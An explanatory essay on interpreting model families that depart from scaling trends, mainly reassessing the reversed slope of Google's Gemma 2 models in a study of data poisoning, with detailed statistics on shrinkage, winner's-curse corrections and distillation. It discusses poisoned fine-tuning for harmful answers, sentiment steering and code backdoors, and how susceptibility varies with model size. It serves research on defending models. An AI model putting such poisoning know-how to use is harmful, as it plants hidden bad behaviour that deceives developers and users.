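# How to read a model family that departs from a scaling trend

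## What a scaling trend plot shows and how a family can depart from it

Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually release them in several sizes, and the larger ones tend to score higher on most tests. A scaling trend is the regular way a measured property changes with model size. Researchers use these trends to forecast what future models will do and to see whether a weakness grows or shrinks as models get bigger. Sometimes a family of related models departs from the trend that the others follow, as Google's Gemma 2 models did in an experiment on poisoned training data. Whether such a departure means anything depends first on how the researchers drew the trend line.

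Each point on the plot is one model. The vertical axis shows a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. The horizontal axis shows model size on a logarithmic scale, so the distance from 1 to 10 billion parameters is the same as the distance from 10 to 100 billion. The pooled trend is a single line fitted to all the points, regardless of who made the models.

Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets; a "7B" model has 7 billion of them. The other common choice is training compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text), a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained Llama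 2 7B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²², operations. Two 7B models, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 10 trillion, have the same position on a parameter axis but are a factor of ten apart on a compute axis.

A developer first trains a base model, which only predicts text, and then often trains it further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned model has the same number of parameters and nearly the same training compute, but it can score very differently. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses only base models in its main analysis to avoid this complication. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds but treats the base and tuned versions of a release as separate families, which raises the number of families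 from 30 to 53.

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases together in several sizes, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its members normally share an architecture, training data and most of the rest of the training recipe, which is everything besides size that goes into a model. The boundaries of a family are partly a matter of convenience, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls the family "a working grouping". Some researchers put several generations of one brand into a single family, even though the recipe may have changed substantially between them.

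### Levels, slopes and odd models

The pooled trend takes no notice of families. A shared-slope regression does, by giving each family s its own level:

score = αₛ + β log N

With logarithms to base 10, β is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase in size, and αₛ moves a family's line up or down. A separate-slope regression lets the effect of size differ between families as well:

score = αₛ + βₛ log N

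A straight line is an approximation. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so many researchers fit an S-shaped curve instead. Some abilities also stay near chance in small models and then climb sharply in larger ones, a pattern known as emergence. The distinction between level and slope also applies to curves.

A family that departs only in level runs parallel to the others, above or below them. Cleaner training data could do this if it helped small and large models equally, and such a family gives no reason to doubt the effect of scale. A departure in slope is a bigger claim, because it means that size has a different effect in that family. If the sign flips, the family has a reversed slope. Slopes are much harder to estimate than levels. Suppose a family has two models a factor of ten apart in size, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The two errors combine to give the slope a standard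 error of about 2.8 points per factor of ten, so a family with a true slope of +3 would show a negative slope about one time in seven.

Sometimes only one model in a family is odd. The developer may have trained the smallest one differently, or the test software may have misread one model's answers. In a family of only three sizes, an odd model at either end looks almost exactly like a different slope, because the points at the ends of the size range have the most leverage over a fitted line. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how strongly small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and extended a pooled line to the size at which this tendency would vanish, 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The paper based its claim about scale on comparisons within families and used the pooled line only as a description.

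### When the pooled line points the wrong way

A trend line fitted to pooled data from several families can mislead. In an invented example, family A has models at 7B and 70B parameters, and family B has models at 1B and 7B.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7B scores 40 | 70B scores 50 | +10 |
| B | 1B scores 60 | 7B scores 70 | +11.8 |
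| All four models, one line | | | −5.4 |

Both families improve with size. B gains its 10 points over a sevenfold increase, equivalent to 11.8 points per tenfold increase. But the least-squares line through all four points falls by 5.4 points per tenfold increase, so anyone who treated that line as the norm would have to call both families exceptions.

The pooled line slopes downward because B's models are both smaller and better. Family is a confound, since it varies with size and also affects the score independently, so the pooled slope mixes the difference between A and B with the effect of scale. A shared-slope regression on the same four points gives +10.8 per tenfold increase in size and puts B about 30 points above A at equal size. The plot also shows a warning sign, because the pooled line passes within a quarter of a point of the 1B and 70B models but misses both 7B models by about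 15. It stays close to the 1B and 70B models because models at the ends of the size range have the most leverage over the slope. Adding 30 points to the 70B model's score changes the pooled slope from −5.4 to +11.5, while adding 30 points to either 7B model's score barely changes it.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can run in either direction. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a student data set built to show the paradox, in which hours of study and grades correlate at +0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within each subgroup.

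*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages. On questions whose answers do not depend on a region, asked in the original language, Google's Gemma 3 4B got 49.6% right and the Swiss model Apertus 70B got 41.4%. In a plot of mostly small Gemma models and large Apertus models, accuracy would appear to fall with size, even though it rises with size within both families.

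Separate slopes also avoid the reversal. In the invented example, however, the fit uses four numbers (two levels and two slopes) to describe four points, so it is perfect and leaves no way to estimate the error.

### Why models of one family are not independent

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that observations are independent, but models in the same family are not. If the developer's training data happened to include a lot of material close to the test, all its models benefit, and treating them as separate observations counts the same accident several times.

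Models tend to get the same questions wrong, especially within a family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that handle both images and text, question by question, and found that their results correlated at 0.67 on average within families and 0.53 across them. By one measure, the 17 had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in a set of 349 models that two from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer. These figures cannot go directly into a regression, because they measure agreement on single questions, not whether two models lie on the same side of a trend line. But shared training would produce both kinds of similarity, and the correlation of 0.53 suggests that even separate families are not wholly independent.

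This matters more when each family has more models. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, shows that if every family has M models, and their contributions to the estimate correlate at ρ within the family, the true variance is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times what the usual formula gives. With three models per family and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance is twice the usual figure, so thirty models from ten families provide about as much information as fifteen independent ones.

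Clustered standard errors are the common remedy for correlated errors within a family. They correct the estimated uncertainty of the fitted line without moving the line. The calculation adds up the contributions of all the models in each family and measures how much these totals vary between families. This allows for any pattern of correlation within a family but assumes that errors in different families are uncorrelated. Giving each family its own level does not remove the need for this correction. MacKinnon and colleagues show that separate levels remove the correlation within a family only if whatever its members share affects them all equally. A training recipe that helps small models more than large ones fails this condition, so some correlation can remain.

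The method also needs a fair number of families. With only a few, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, so chance results can be mistaken for real ones. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend checking the result with a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial data sets from the real one, and by refitting the line with each cluster left out in turn. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) proposes corrected standard errors, which can give substantially different test results from the standard ones when clusters are few.

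Clustering helps very little when only one family is exceptional, because a term that gives that family its own slope is estimated from that family alone. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss the equivalent case in economics, where only one group received a policy, and call inference in that case "extremely unreliable".

A regression with random slopes is better suited to the question. It treats the family slopes as draws from one common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates the distribution's average and spread. The spread describes how much slopes ordinarily vary between families, which a reader needs to know to judge an unusual family. The regression also pulls each family's estimated slope toward the average, and it pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

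Romanou and colleagues used random slopes to study how accuracy grows with size in open models. Their slopes are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, per unit of log size:

| Family | Models | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |

All six slopes are positive, but the largest is seven times the smallest. If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.2 in Apertus and 3.7 in Gemma. The factor of seven is rough, because four of the six slopes rest on two models each and the Gemma slope combines a first-generation 7B model with later Gemma 3 models.

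Leaving out random slopes can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the standard error of one effect rose from 0.143 to 0.217 once the researchers let effects vary across models and families. All four of their larger regressions were also "singular", meaning there was too little data to estimate all of that variation.

### How much families ordinarily differ

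In 2024, Ruan and colleagues made the first broad attempt to describe such differences. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families and later added 20 newer models as a test, for a total of about 100 public models. Scores on different benchmarks were so closely correlated that one combined measure of general capability captured nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, this measure grew in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Both the level and the slope of the line differed between families. Ruan and colleagues call these relationships observational scaling laws, and they interpret the differences to mean that some families gain more capability than others from the same compute. The high R² deserves some caution because an open family usually has only three to five sizes, and a line can easily fit that few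 points well.

*Sloth*, from later the same year, is a similar model that needs less data from each family. It describes performance through a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following. Each family has its own level on each skill, but all families share the same slopes, so one model from a new family is enough to predict how its larger models will perform. Maia Polo and colleagues found that this often predicted better than the alternatives, even when they had two models from the new family, enough to fit a separate slope. A shared slope can predict better even when families' true slopes differ, because a slope fitted to two noisy points is unreliable, so this result doesn't show that the slopes are equal.

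Cai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Sloth*, have since treated the family level as a random variable, again with shared slopes. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values assumes that the number of families grows while the number of models in each stays fixed. More families can therefore make up for having few models in each when the aim is to learn the general pattern, but not when it is to learn the slope of one particular family.

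Differences in level between families can be much larger than the effect of size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), going from Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B changed the measured quantity by about 1.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. Going from Qwen3 4B to the somewhat smaller Llama 3.2 3B changed it by about 19 points.

The largest recent collection of models suggests that exceptions to scaling trends are common. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them fine-tuned from a much smaller number of base models. They found outliers in all families, and estimated an upper boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed, rather than an average line. For fine-tuned models, this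 boundary rose steadily with compute on most tests, but base models with more compute quite often scored below those with less. It is therefore not unusual for a base model to score below a smaller one, and one such pair is weak evidence that its family scales differently.

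## Gemma 2 and data poisoning: is the reversed slope more than chance?

The Gemma 2 exception comes from an experiment at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models pick up bad behaviour more readily when a small share of their training examples is harmful. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families: Gemma and Gemma 2 from Google, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2 from Alibaba, and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI.

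The researchers fine-tuned the models on three datasets, Harmful QA, Sentiment Steering and Code Backdoor. Each had 5,000 examples and came in several versions, with between 0 and 2% of the examples harmful. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, another language model rated the bad behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 for Harmful QA and from −1 to 1 for the other two. The outcome is the increase in this score from its value before fine-tuning.

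The main analysis is a shared-slope regression that also controls for the percentage of harmful examples. After five epochs the slope was 0.063 for Harmful QA, 0.040 for Sentiment Steering and 0.024 for Code Backdoor. All three are positive, so larger models learned more bad behaviour, but the third is not statistically significant (p = 0.129). The regression appears to use the natural logarithm of model size, since the marks on the size axis of the plots are a factor of e apart. If so, a slope of 0.063 means that a model ten times larger learned about 0.145 more on the 0-to-1 scale.

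Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with its larger models learning less of the bad behaviour than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had no hypothesis about which family would have the strongest or weakest trend, and they singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results.

### Picking the lowest of eight slopes

Suppose all eight families have the same true slope, 0.06, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. By chance alone, the lowest of the eight estimates would average about −0.025, and at least one would be negative in three out of four such experiments. In about one in six, the lowest estimate would be below −0.06, a reversed slope steeper than the true one. If the researchers had named one family in advance, the chance of its estimate being that low would be only about 2%.

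This is selection bias. The estimate for any one family is right on average, but the lowest estimate tends to be too low, because bad luck helped to make it the lowest. Economists call this the winner's curse, since it usually concerns the best of several options. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, show that it gets worse as the number of candidates grows and disappears when one candidate is far ahead of the rest. When they reanalysed an experiment on charitable giving, their corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the lower end of the usual confidence interval. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that choosing the machine-learning model with the best test score causes the same bias.

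Gemma 2 is at the bottom of the ranking, where estimates are biased downward. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this bias. The FAR.AI study applies two corrections to Gemma 2's slope.

### The shrinkage correction

The first correction treats the true slopes of the eight families as draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a family's estimated slope is b, with standard error s, the corrected slope is a weighted average of the estimate and the mean:

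corrected slope = w × b + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

A noisier estimate gets a smaller weight w. The corrected slope is still uncertain, with standard deviation s√w, and these two values together give the probability that the true slope is negative.

In an invented example, a family has an estimated slope of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and slopes across families have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The weight on the family's own estimate is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0025), or 0.59. The corrected slope is 0.59 × (−0.10) + 0.41 × 0.06, or −0.034. Its standard deviation is 0.038, so the chance that the true slope is negative is about 82%. The raw estimate alone would give 98%.

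The answer depends heavily on the standard error and the spread:

| Estimate | Standard error | Spread between families | Corrected slope | Chance that the true slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.034 | 82% |
| −0.10 | 0.075 | 0.06 | −0.002 | 52% |
| −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.018 | 25% |

If the bell curve is right, shrinkage also removes the selection bias, because the formula allows for how rare a true slope as extreme as −0.10 would be. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) describe the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an extended version of the study. They estimated the mean and spread from the eight slopes and accounted for any correlation between the estimates.

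### The hybrid correction

The second correction comes from *Inference on Winners* and makes no assumption about how true slopes vary between families. It combines two older approaches.

The conditional approach takes as given that the family came out lowest. Suppose again that its estimate is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and that the next-lowest family came out at 0.00. The first family is lowest only if its estimate falls below 0.00, so its possible estimates follow a bell curve with everything above 0.00 cut off. The conditional estimate is the true slope for which −0.10 would be the median of that cut-off curve. Here it is about −0.098, so the correction is tiny. If the next-lowest family had come out at −0.09, the conditional estimate would be about +0.065. Families with much higher true slopes occasionally come out lowest, usually by a small margin, so a near tie is weak evidence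 of a low slope, and the confidence interval can become very wide.

The projection approach makes the intervals for all eight families wide enough that, 95% of the time, every one of them contains its true slope. The interval for the chosen family is then valid no matter how the researchers chose it, but it is wider than necessary when one family clearly stands apart.

The hybrid method behaves much like the conditional method when the chosen family stands well apart from the others, and uses the projection interval to limit the width when there is a near tie. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker than the conditional one. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that a 95% hybrid interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average across all the families that might have come out lowest, but not necessarily 95% of the time when a particular family does. Bowen and colleagues describe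 their hybrid estimate as though it had the stronger guarantee, which would hold specifically when Gemma 2 is the family selected.

Neither correction is the standard one. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best choice depends on what the estimate is for, and for many purposes nobody has yet identified an optimal method. Reporting both was sensible because they rest on different assumptions.

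### Results for the three datasets

After five epochs the two corrections gave these results for Gemma 2:

| Dataset | Slope after shrinkage | Chance that the true slope is negative | Hybrid estimate | 95% hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | −0.063 | 96.2% | −0.122 | −0.207 to −0.035 |
| Sentiment Steering | −0.141 | over 99.9% | −0.141 | −0.224 to −0.058 |
| Code Backdoor | −0.011 | 63.7% | −0.028 | −0.106 to 0.050 |

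Sentiment Steering gives the clearest evidence of a reversed slope. The two methods agree closely after every epoch but the first, and all five hybrid intervals are entirely below zero. Gemma 2 comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A slope of −0.141 means that the largest model learned about 0.37 less than the smallest, on a scale from −1 to 1.

On Harmful QA, the methods give slopes of the same sign, but the hybrid slope is about twice as steep as the shrinkage slope. It implies a difference of 0.32 between the smallest and largest models, compared with 0.16 after shrinkage. The hybrid method corrects only for how Gemma 2 was chosen, while shrinkage also pulls the slope toward those of the other families. The hybrid interval includes zero after each of the first two epochs and excludes it after each of the last three.

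The Code Backdoor results do not support a reversed slope. All five hybrid intervals include zero, and the shrunken slope is positive after the second epoch and slightly negative after the others. The final interval also includes 0.024, the slope shared by all the families on this dataset, so Gemma 2 may not be an exception there.

The two datasets that support a reversed slope don't confirm it independently. Both consist mostly of harmless passages from books, with at most 2% of other material mixed in, whereas Code Backdoor uses harmless code. If the way the Gemma 2 models respond to fine-tuning on book passages affected their scores, the effect would show up in both book-based datasets. The five epochs aren't separate experiments either, because they are successive stages of the same training runs.

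### Leaving Gemma 2 out

Gemma 2 also has a large effect on the shared slope. With all eight families in the regression, the slope is significant at the 5% level in 7 of the 15 combinations of dataset and epoch: all five epochs for Harmful QA, the last two for Sentiment Steering and none for Code Backdoor. Without Gemma 2, it is significant in 14 of the 15, and the exception, the first epoch of Code Backdoor, is borderline.

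The study's main claim is that larger models are significantly more susceptible to data poisoning. This holds on two of three datasets at the end of training when Gemma 2 is included, and on all three when it is excluded. Bowen and colleagues kept all eight families in their main table and mentioned the result without Gemma 2 in the text. They argue that Gemma 2's influence is a concern if other developers can't reproduce its trend, because the average would then understate the problem for them.

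That argument is reasonable, but part of the improvement in significance comes simply from dropping the lowest estimate. In the invented example with eight identical families, doing so raises the average from 0.06 to about 0.072, even though the dropped family was not exceptional. It also removes the estimate furthest from the others, so the remaining slopes look more consistent than they are. Choosing which family to leave out after seeing the data creates the same selection bias as choosing which one to study, this time in favour of the headline result. A fairer check would leave out each family in turn, as MacKinnon and colleagues recommend, and report the full range of slopes. The study reports only the refit without Gemma 2.

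Whether to include Gemma 2 also depends on what the trend is for. The slope without it describes the other seven families. A forecast for future families needs to allow for another one behaving like Gemma 2, because one family in eight is too many to ignore.

### How reliable are the standard errors?

Both corrections depend on the standard errors being right, and those are the weakest part of the analysis. For the shared slope, Bowen and colleagues write in the text that they clustered the standard errors by model, but in the table's caption that they clustered them by family, so it isn't clear which they did.

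If they clustered by family, there were only eight clusters. The printed p-values match a normal distribution, which is a good approximation only when there are many clusters. With eight, the usual choice is a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. With the same slopes and standard errors, the p-value then rises from 0.001 to about 0.015 for Harmful QA, and from 0.022 to just over 0.05 for Sentiment Steering. If they clustered by model, there were 24 clusters, and the p-value for Sentiment Steering is about 0.03. But clustering by model ignores any correlation between models of one family that the family's own level doesn't account for.

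The standard error of Gemma 2's own slope has a more serious problem. Clustering by family doesn't work there because, once a family has its own level and slope, least squares makes its models' contributions cancel out, and the standard error is at or near zero. Bowen and colleagues say that they clustered by model in this regression, which leaves at most three clusters for Gemma 2. The standard error then depends mainly on how close three points are to a straight line, and they can be close by luck. For a family with only two models, such as Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, the line fits perfectly and the standard error is again close to zero, so shrinkage would treat that family's slope as known almost exactly.

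One of the results suggests that something did go wrong. After the first epoch of Harmful QA, shrinkage gives Gemma 2 a slope of −0.020 and a chance of more than 99.9% that the true slope is negative. Both figures can be right only if the slope's standard deviation is below 0.007. The hybrid estimate at the same point is −0.004, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.060. Even allowing for the extra width that the method adds, this interval implies a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large for shrinkage to have produced near certainty from so small a slope. According to Bowen and colleagues, both corrections start from the same regression, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and the 99.9% deserves little weight.

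A larger standard error could change the conclusion for Harmful QA. If the hybrid intervals after five epochs were 50% wider, the Harmful QA interval would just include zero, but the Sentiment Steering interval would still be entirely below it. This is only a rough test, because a larger standard error would also shift the hybrid estimate.

### One bell curve for all families

The shrinkage correction also assumes that the true slopes of all eight families come from one bell curve. Andrews and colleagues show that this kind of correction removes selection bias when the bell curve matches the real distribution of effects, but is not guaranteed to otherwise. In simulations based on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, it reduced the bias without eliminating it.

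Shrinkage could correct Gemma 2's slope too much or too little. If Google's recipe for Gemma 2 differed in a way that matters here, such as its use of distillation, the other families are the wrong comparison, and shrinkage makes a real reversal look too small. But Gemma 2 is also one of the eight slopes that determine the spread. If the other seven are nearly equal, an extreme estimate for Gemma 2 widens the bell curve and so weakens its own correction. Eight slopes are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and the spread can change the result considerably. In the invented example above, reducing it from 0.06 to 0.03 lowered the chance of a negative slope from 82% to 25%.

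The assumption also requires the slopes to be independent draws, but the eight families come from only four developers, and three of the families are successive generations of Llama. If generations from one developer resemble each other, the study provides less information about how much families ordinarily differ than eight independent families would.

The hybrid correction avoids these assumptions, so its results for Sentiment Steering are the best evidence that the reversal is more than chance. A reversed slope is likely for Harmful QA, but the evidence is weaker. New fine-tuning runs on the Gemma 2 models would be a more direct test than any correction, because the researchers would have chosen the family before seeing the new data.

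## Gemma 2 and data poisoning: what could have reversed the slope

Even if fine-tuning the Gemma 2 models again reproduced the reversed slope, that wouldn't show that Google had made its larger models resistant to poisoning. The slope would also be negative if the 2B model were unusually easy to poison and the two larger ones behaved like models from other families. Bowen and colleagues raise both possibilities and note that Gemma 2 2B is more vulnerable than other models of about its size. They also mention distillation as a possible cause, in which case the three sizes would not be comparable because Google trained them in different ways.

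The practical lesson depends on which explanation is right. If the large models are robust, other developers could learn from them how to protect their own, but if the small model is fragile, the result would only be a warning about how Google trained it.

The remark about the 2B model is only weak evidence that the small model is unusually fragile. The Llama and Yi families in the study start at 6 to 8 billion parameters, so only the first Gemma family and the two Qwen families have models near 2 billion to compare it with. Bowen and colleagues don't make the same comparison for the 27B model, which could be unusually robust even if the 2B model is unusually fragile.

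### How one model can set the sign

A fitted slope is a weighted sum of the scores. If x is the natural logarithm of a model's size and x̄ is the average of x over the three models, the model's weight is

weight = (x − x̄) / (sum of (x − x̄)² over the three models)

For 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the logarithms are 0.69, 2.20 and 3.30, and their average is 2.06. The distances from the average are −1.37, +0.14 and +1.23, and the squares of these add up to 3.41. Dividing each distance by 3.41 gives

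slope = −0.40 × (2B score) + 0.04 × (9B score) + 0.36 × (27B score)

The 9B model has little effect on the slope, because it sits almost exactly halfway between the other two on a logarithmic scale. Its effect is even smaller with the exact parameter counts (2.6, 9.2 and 27.2 billion), which give the three models weights of −0.44, +0.02 and +0.41. The slope is therefore little more than a comparison between the smallest model and the largest.

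The estimated slope for Sentiment Steering, −0.141, depends mostly on the smallest and largest models. It would be zero if the 2B model had learned 0.35 less of the bad behaviour, or if the 27B model had learned 0.39 more. The 9B model's score would have to rise by about 3.6 to have the same effect, which is impossible on a scale only 2 wide.

Very different sets of scores can therefore give the same slope. In the invented examples below, the first family follows an ordinary upward trend and the other four have a reversed slope of the same size.

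| Invented family | 2B | 9B | 27B | Slope | Slope without the 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Fragile 2B | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Robust 27B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Robustness grows steadily with size | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Distillation makes the 2B and 9B fragile | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.24 |

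Distance from the fitted line does not help identify the odd model. In the family with the fragile 2B model, that model's leverage pulls the line to within 0.04 of it, while the line is 0.09 away from the ordinary 9B model.

Statistical significance does not help identify the cause either. If something in the 2B model's training made it fragile, the slope would be negative in every repetition of the experiment, and it would rightly remain significant after the corrections that Bowen and colleagues applied, because it would not be due to chance.

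### Google did not train the three sizes in the same way

Google DeepMind's Gemma Team describes the training recipe in *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the models. The 27B model learned in the usual way, by predicting the token that actually came next in the text. The 2B and 9B models learned by distillation. A larger model, the teacher, gave a probability to every possible next token, and training pushed the smaller model, the student, to match those probabilities. Formally, the student minimises

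−Σ P_teacher(token) × log P_student(token)

summed over all possible next tokens and over the training text. A student gets more information this way, since it learns which other continuations were plausible and how plausible they were.

| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training method | distillation | distillation | next-token prediction |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 13 trillion |
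| Tokens per parameter | 765 | 866 | 477 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.1 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The last two rows are calculated from the exact parameter counts, and the compute figures exclude the compute used to run the teacher. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters grow about 10-fold and training compute about 68-fold. Plotting the scores against compute would make the slope less steep, but its sign would still depend almost entirely on the same two models.

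Distillation improved ability substantially. When the Gemma Team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, it averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks with ordinary training and 67.7 with distillation from a 7B teacher. In another test, distillation lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 for models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters (from 23 to 21, 19 to 17 and 17 to 15). A benefit that is similar at every size would mainly raise scores across a family, with little effect on the slope. However, Google distilled only two of the three Gemma 2 models, so the effect of distillation is hard to separate from the effect of size.

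Distillation can also change what a model is good at. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) varied how much models with 1 billion parameters learned from a teacher. In pre-training, moderate distillation tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, a later stage on selected data, it still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. The mid-training result is less relevant to Gemma 2, where pre-training is the stage that matters. But factual recall also began to fall in pre-training when distillation was strong, and Google's formula relies on the teacher's probabilities alone. These results make an uneven effect plausible, but the study did not test poisoning, so it does not show that distilled models are easier to poison.

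Distillation alone does not easily explain a fragile 2B model, because it should have affected the 9B model too. Suppose that the Gemma 2 models would otherwise have followed the slope shared by all the families on Sentiment Steering, 0.040, and that distillation made both smaller models more vulnerable by the same amount. That amount would have to be about 0.50 to bring the slope down to −0.141. The 9B model would then have learned about 0.46 more of the bad behaviour than the 27B model, and it would stand out from other models of its size as clearly as the 2B does. Bowen and colleagues single out only the 2B. If the 9B model is ordinary, distillation could still have contributed alongside something else, such as the 2B model's much shorter training.

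The 27B model also learned from a teacher model. After pre-training, Google fine-tuned the Gemma 2 models on responses written mostly by a larger model, and used distillation again at this stage. Bowen and colleagues worked with models that had already had this kind of training. The training recipes for the 27B model and the others therefore differ less than the labels "distilled" and "not distilled" suggest.

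### Starting scores and ceilings

The poisoning study compares each model's score after fine-tuning with its score before, which is sensible because models behave differently to begin with. But the score cannot exceed 1, so a model that starts high has less room to rise. In the invented example below, fine-tuning moves each model a little over 60% of the way from its starting score to 1.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
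|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 9B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 27B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The 27B model has the highest harmfulness score after fine-tuning but the smallest change in score. The slope is +0.04 for the final scores and −0.08 for the changes, so whether the family's slope is reversed depends only on the choice of baseline.

For Harmful QA, where scores run from 0 to 1, the real starting scores probably did not differ enough to reverse the slope. If all three Gemma 2 models had ended at the same score, the 27B model would have had to start about 0.32 above the 2B model to produce the hybrid estimate of −0.122. In the *Gemma 2* report, Google's human raters found the three sizes about equally safe when compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with scores of 57.5% for the 2B model, 57.8% for the 9B and 55% for the 27B. The raters used different prompts from Bowen and colleagues,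 but a gap of 0.32 would be surprising in models with such similar ratings.

Sentiment Steering is harder to judge. Its score multiplies how unfavourable a model's answers about a politician are by how specific and persuasive they are, so favourable answers score below zero. A larger model that writes more detailed answers and leans favourable would start lower than a small one and have more room to rise, which works against a reversed slope, while one that starts closer to neutral would have less room. Reporting the scores before and after fine-tuning separately for each size would resolve this for both datasets.

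Another possible baseline, besides the score before fine-tuning, is the score after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on harmless text can itself weaken a model's safety training, so the harmful examples may not account for all of the change. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) controlled for this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then measured how much worse the first behaved on unrelated questions. Bowen and colleagues could make a similar comparison from their own data, because one version of each dataset contained no harmful examples. If the 2B model's score rises almost as much after training on that version as on the poisoned ones, then fine-tuning in general weakens its safety training, and it has not learned unusually much from the harmful examples.

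Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60, which remained when they controlled for size). This may be partly arithmetic, since a model that starts with a higher score has more room to drop, and they caution that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. If Gemma 2 2B started out better behaved than the larger models, that could reverse the slope in the same way, but Google's safety ratings show little sign that it started out better.

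### The same settings for every size

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned all the models with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. The adapter's rank, which controls its size, was 16 by default.

The same training settings can affect models of different sizes differently. The layers of Gemma 2 27B are twice as wide as those of the 2B model, so a rank-16 adapter for a square matrix of that width has about 0.7% as many parameters as the matrix in the 27B model, compared with 1.4% in the 2B. A learning rate that suits one size may also be too high or too low for another. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate learning rate for each open model. When they cut the rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default, about three quarters of the unwanted change in behaviour disappeared,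 while the model kept 98% of its performance on the task it was learning.

The fine-tuning method can matter even more. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models in their *PoisonForge* benchmark and found that poisoning succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA and 4.7% of the time when they trained all of a model's parameters. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt Bowen and colleagues' expectation that full fine-tuning would probably give similar results.

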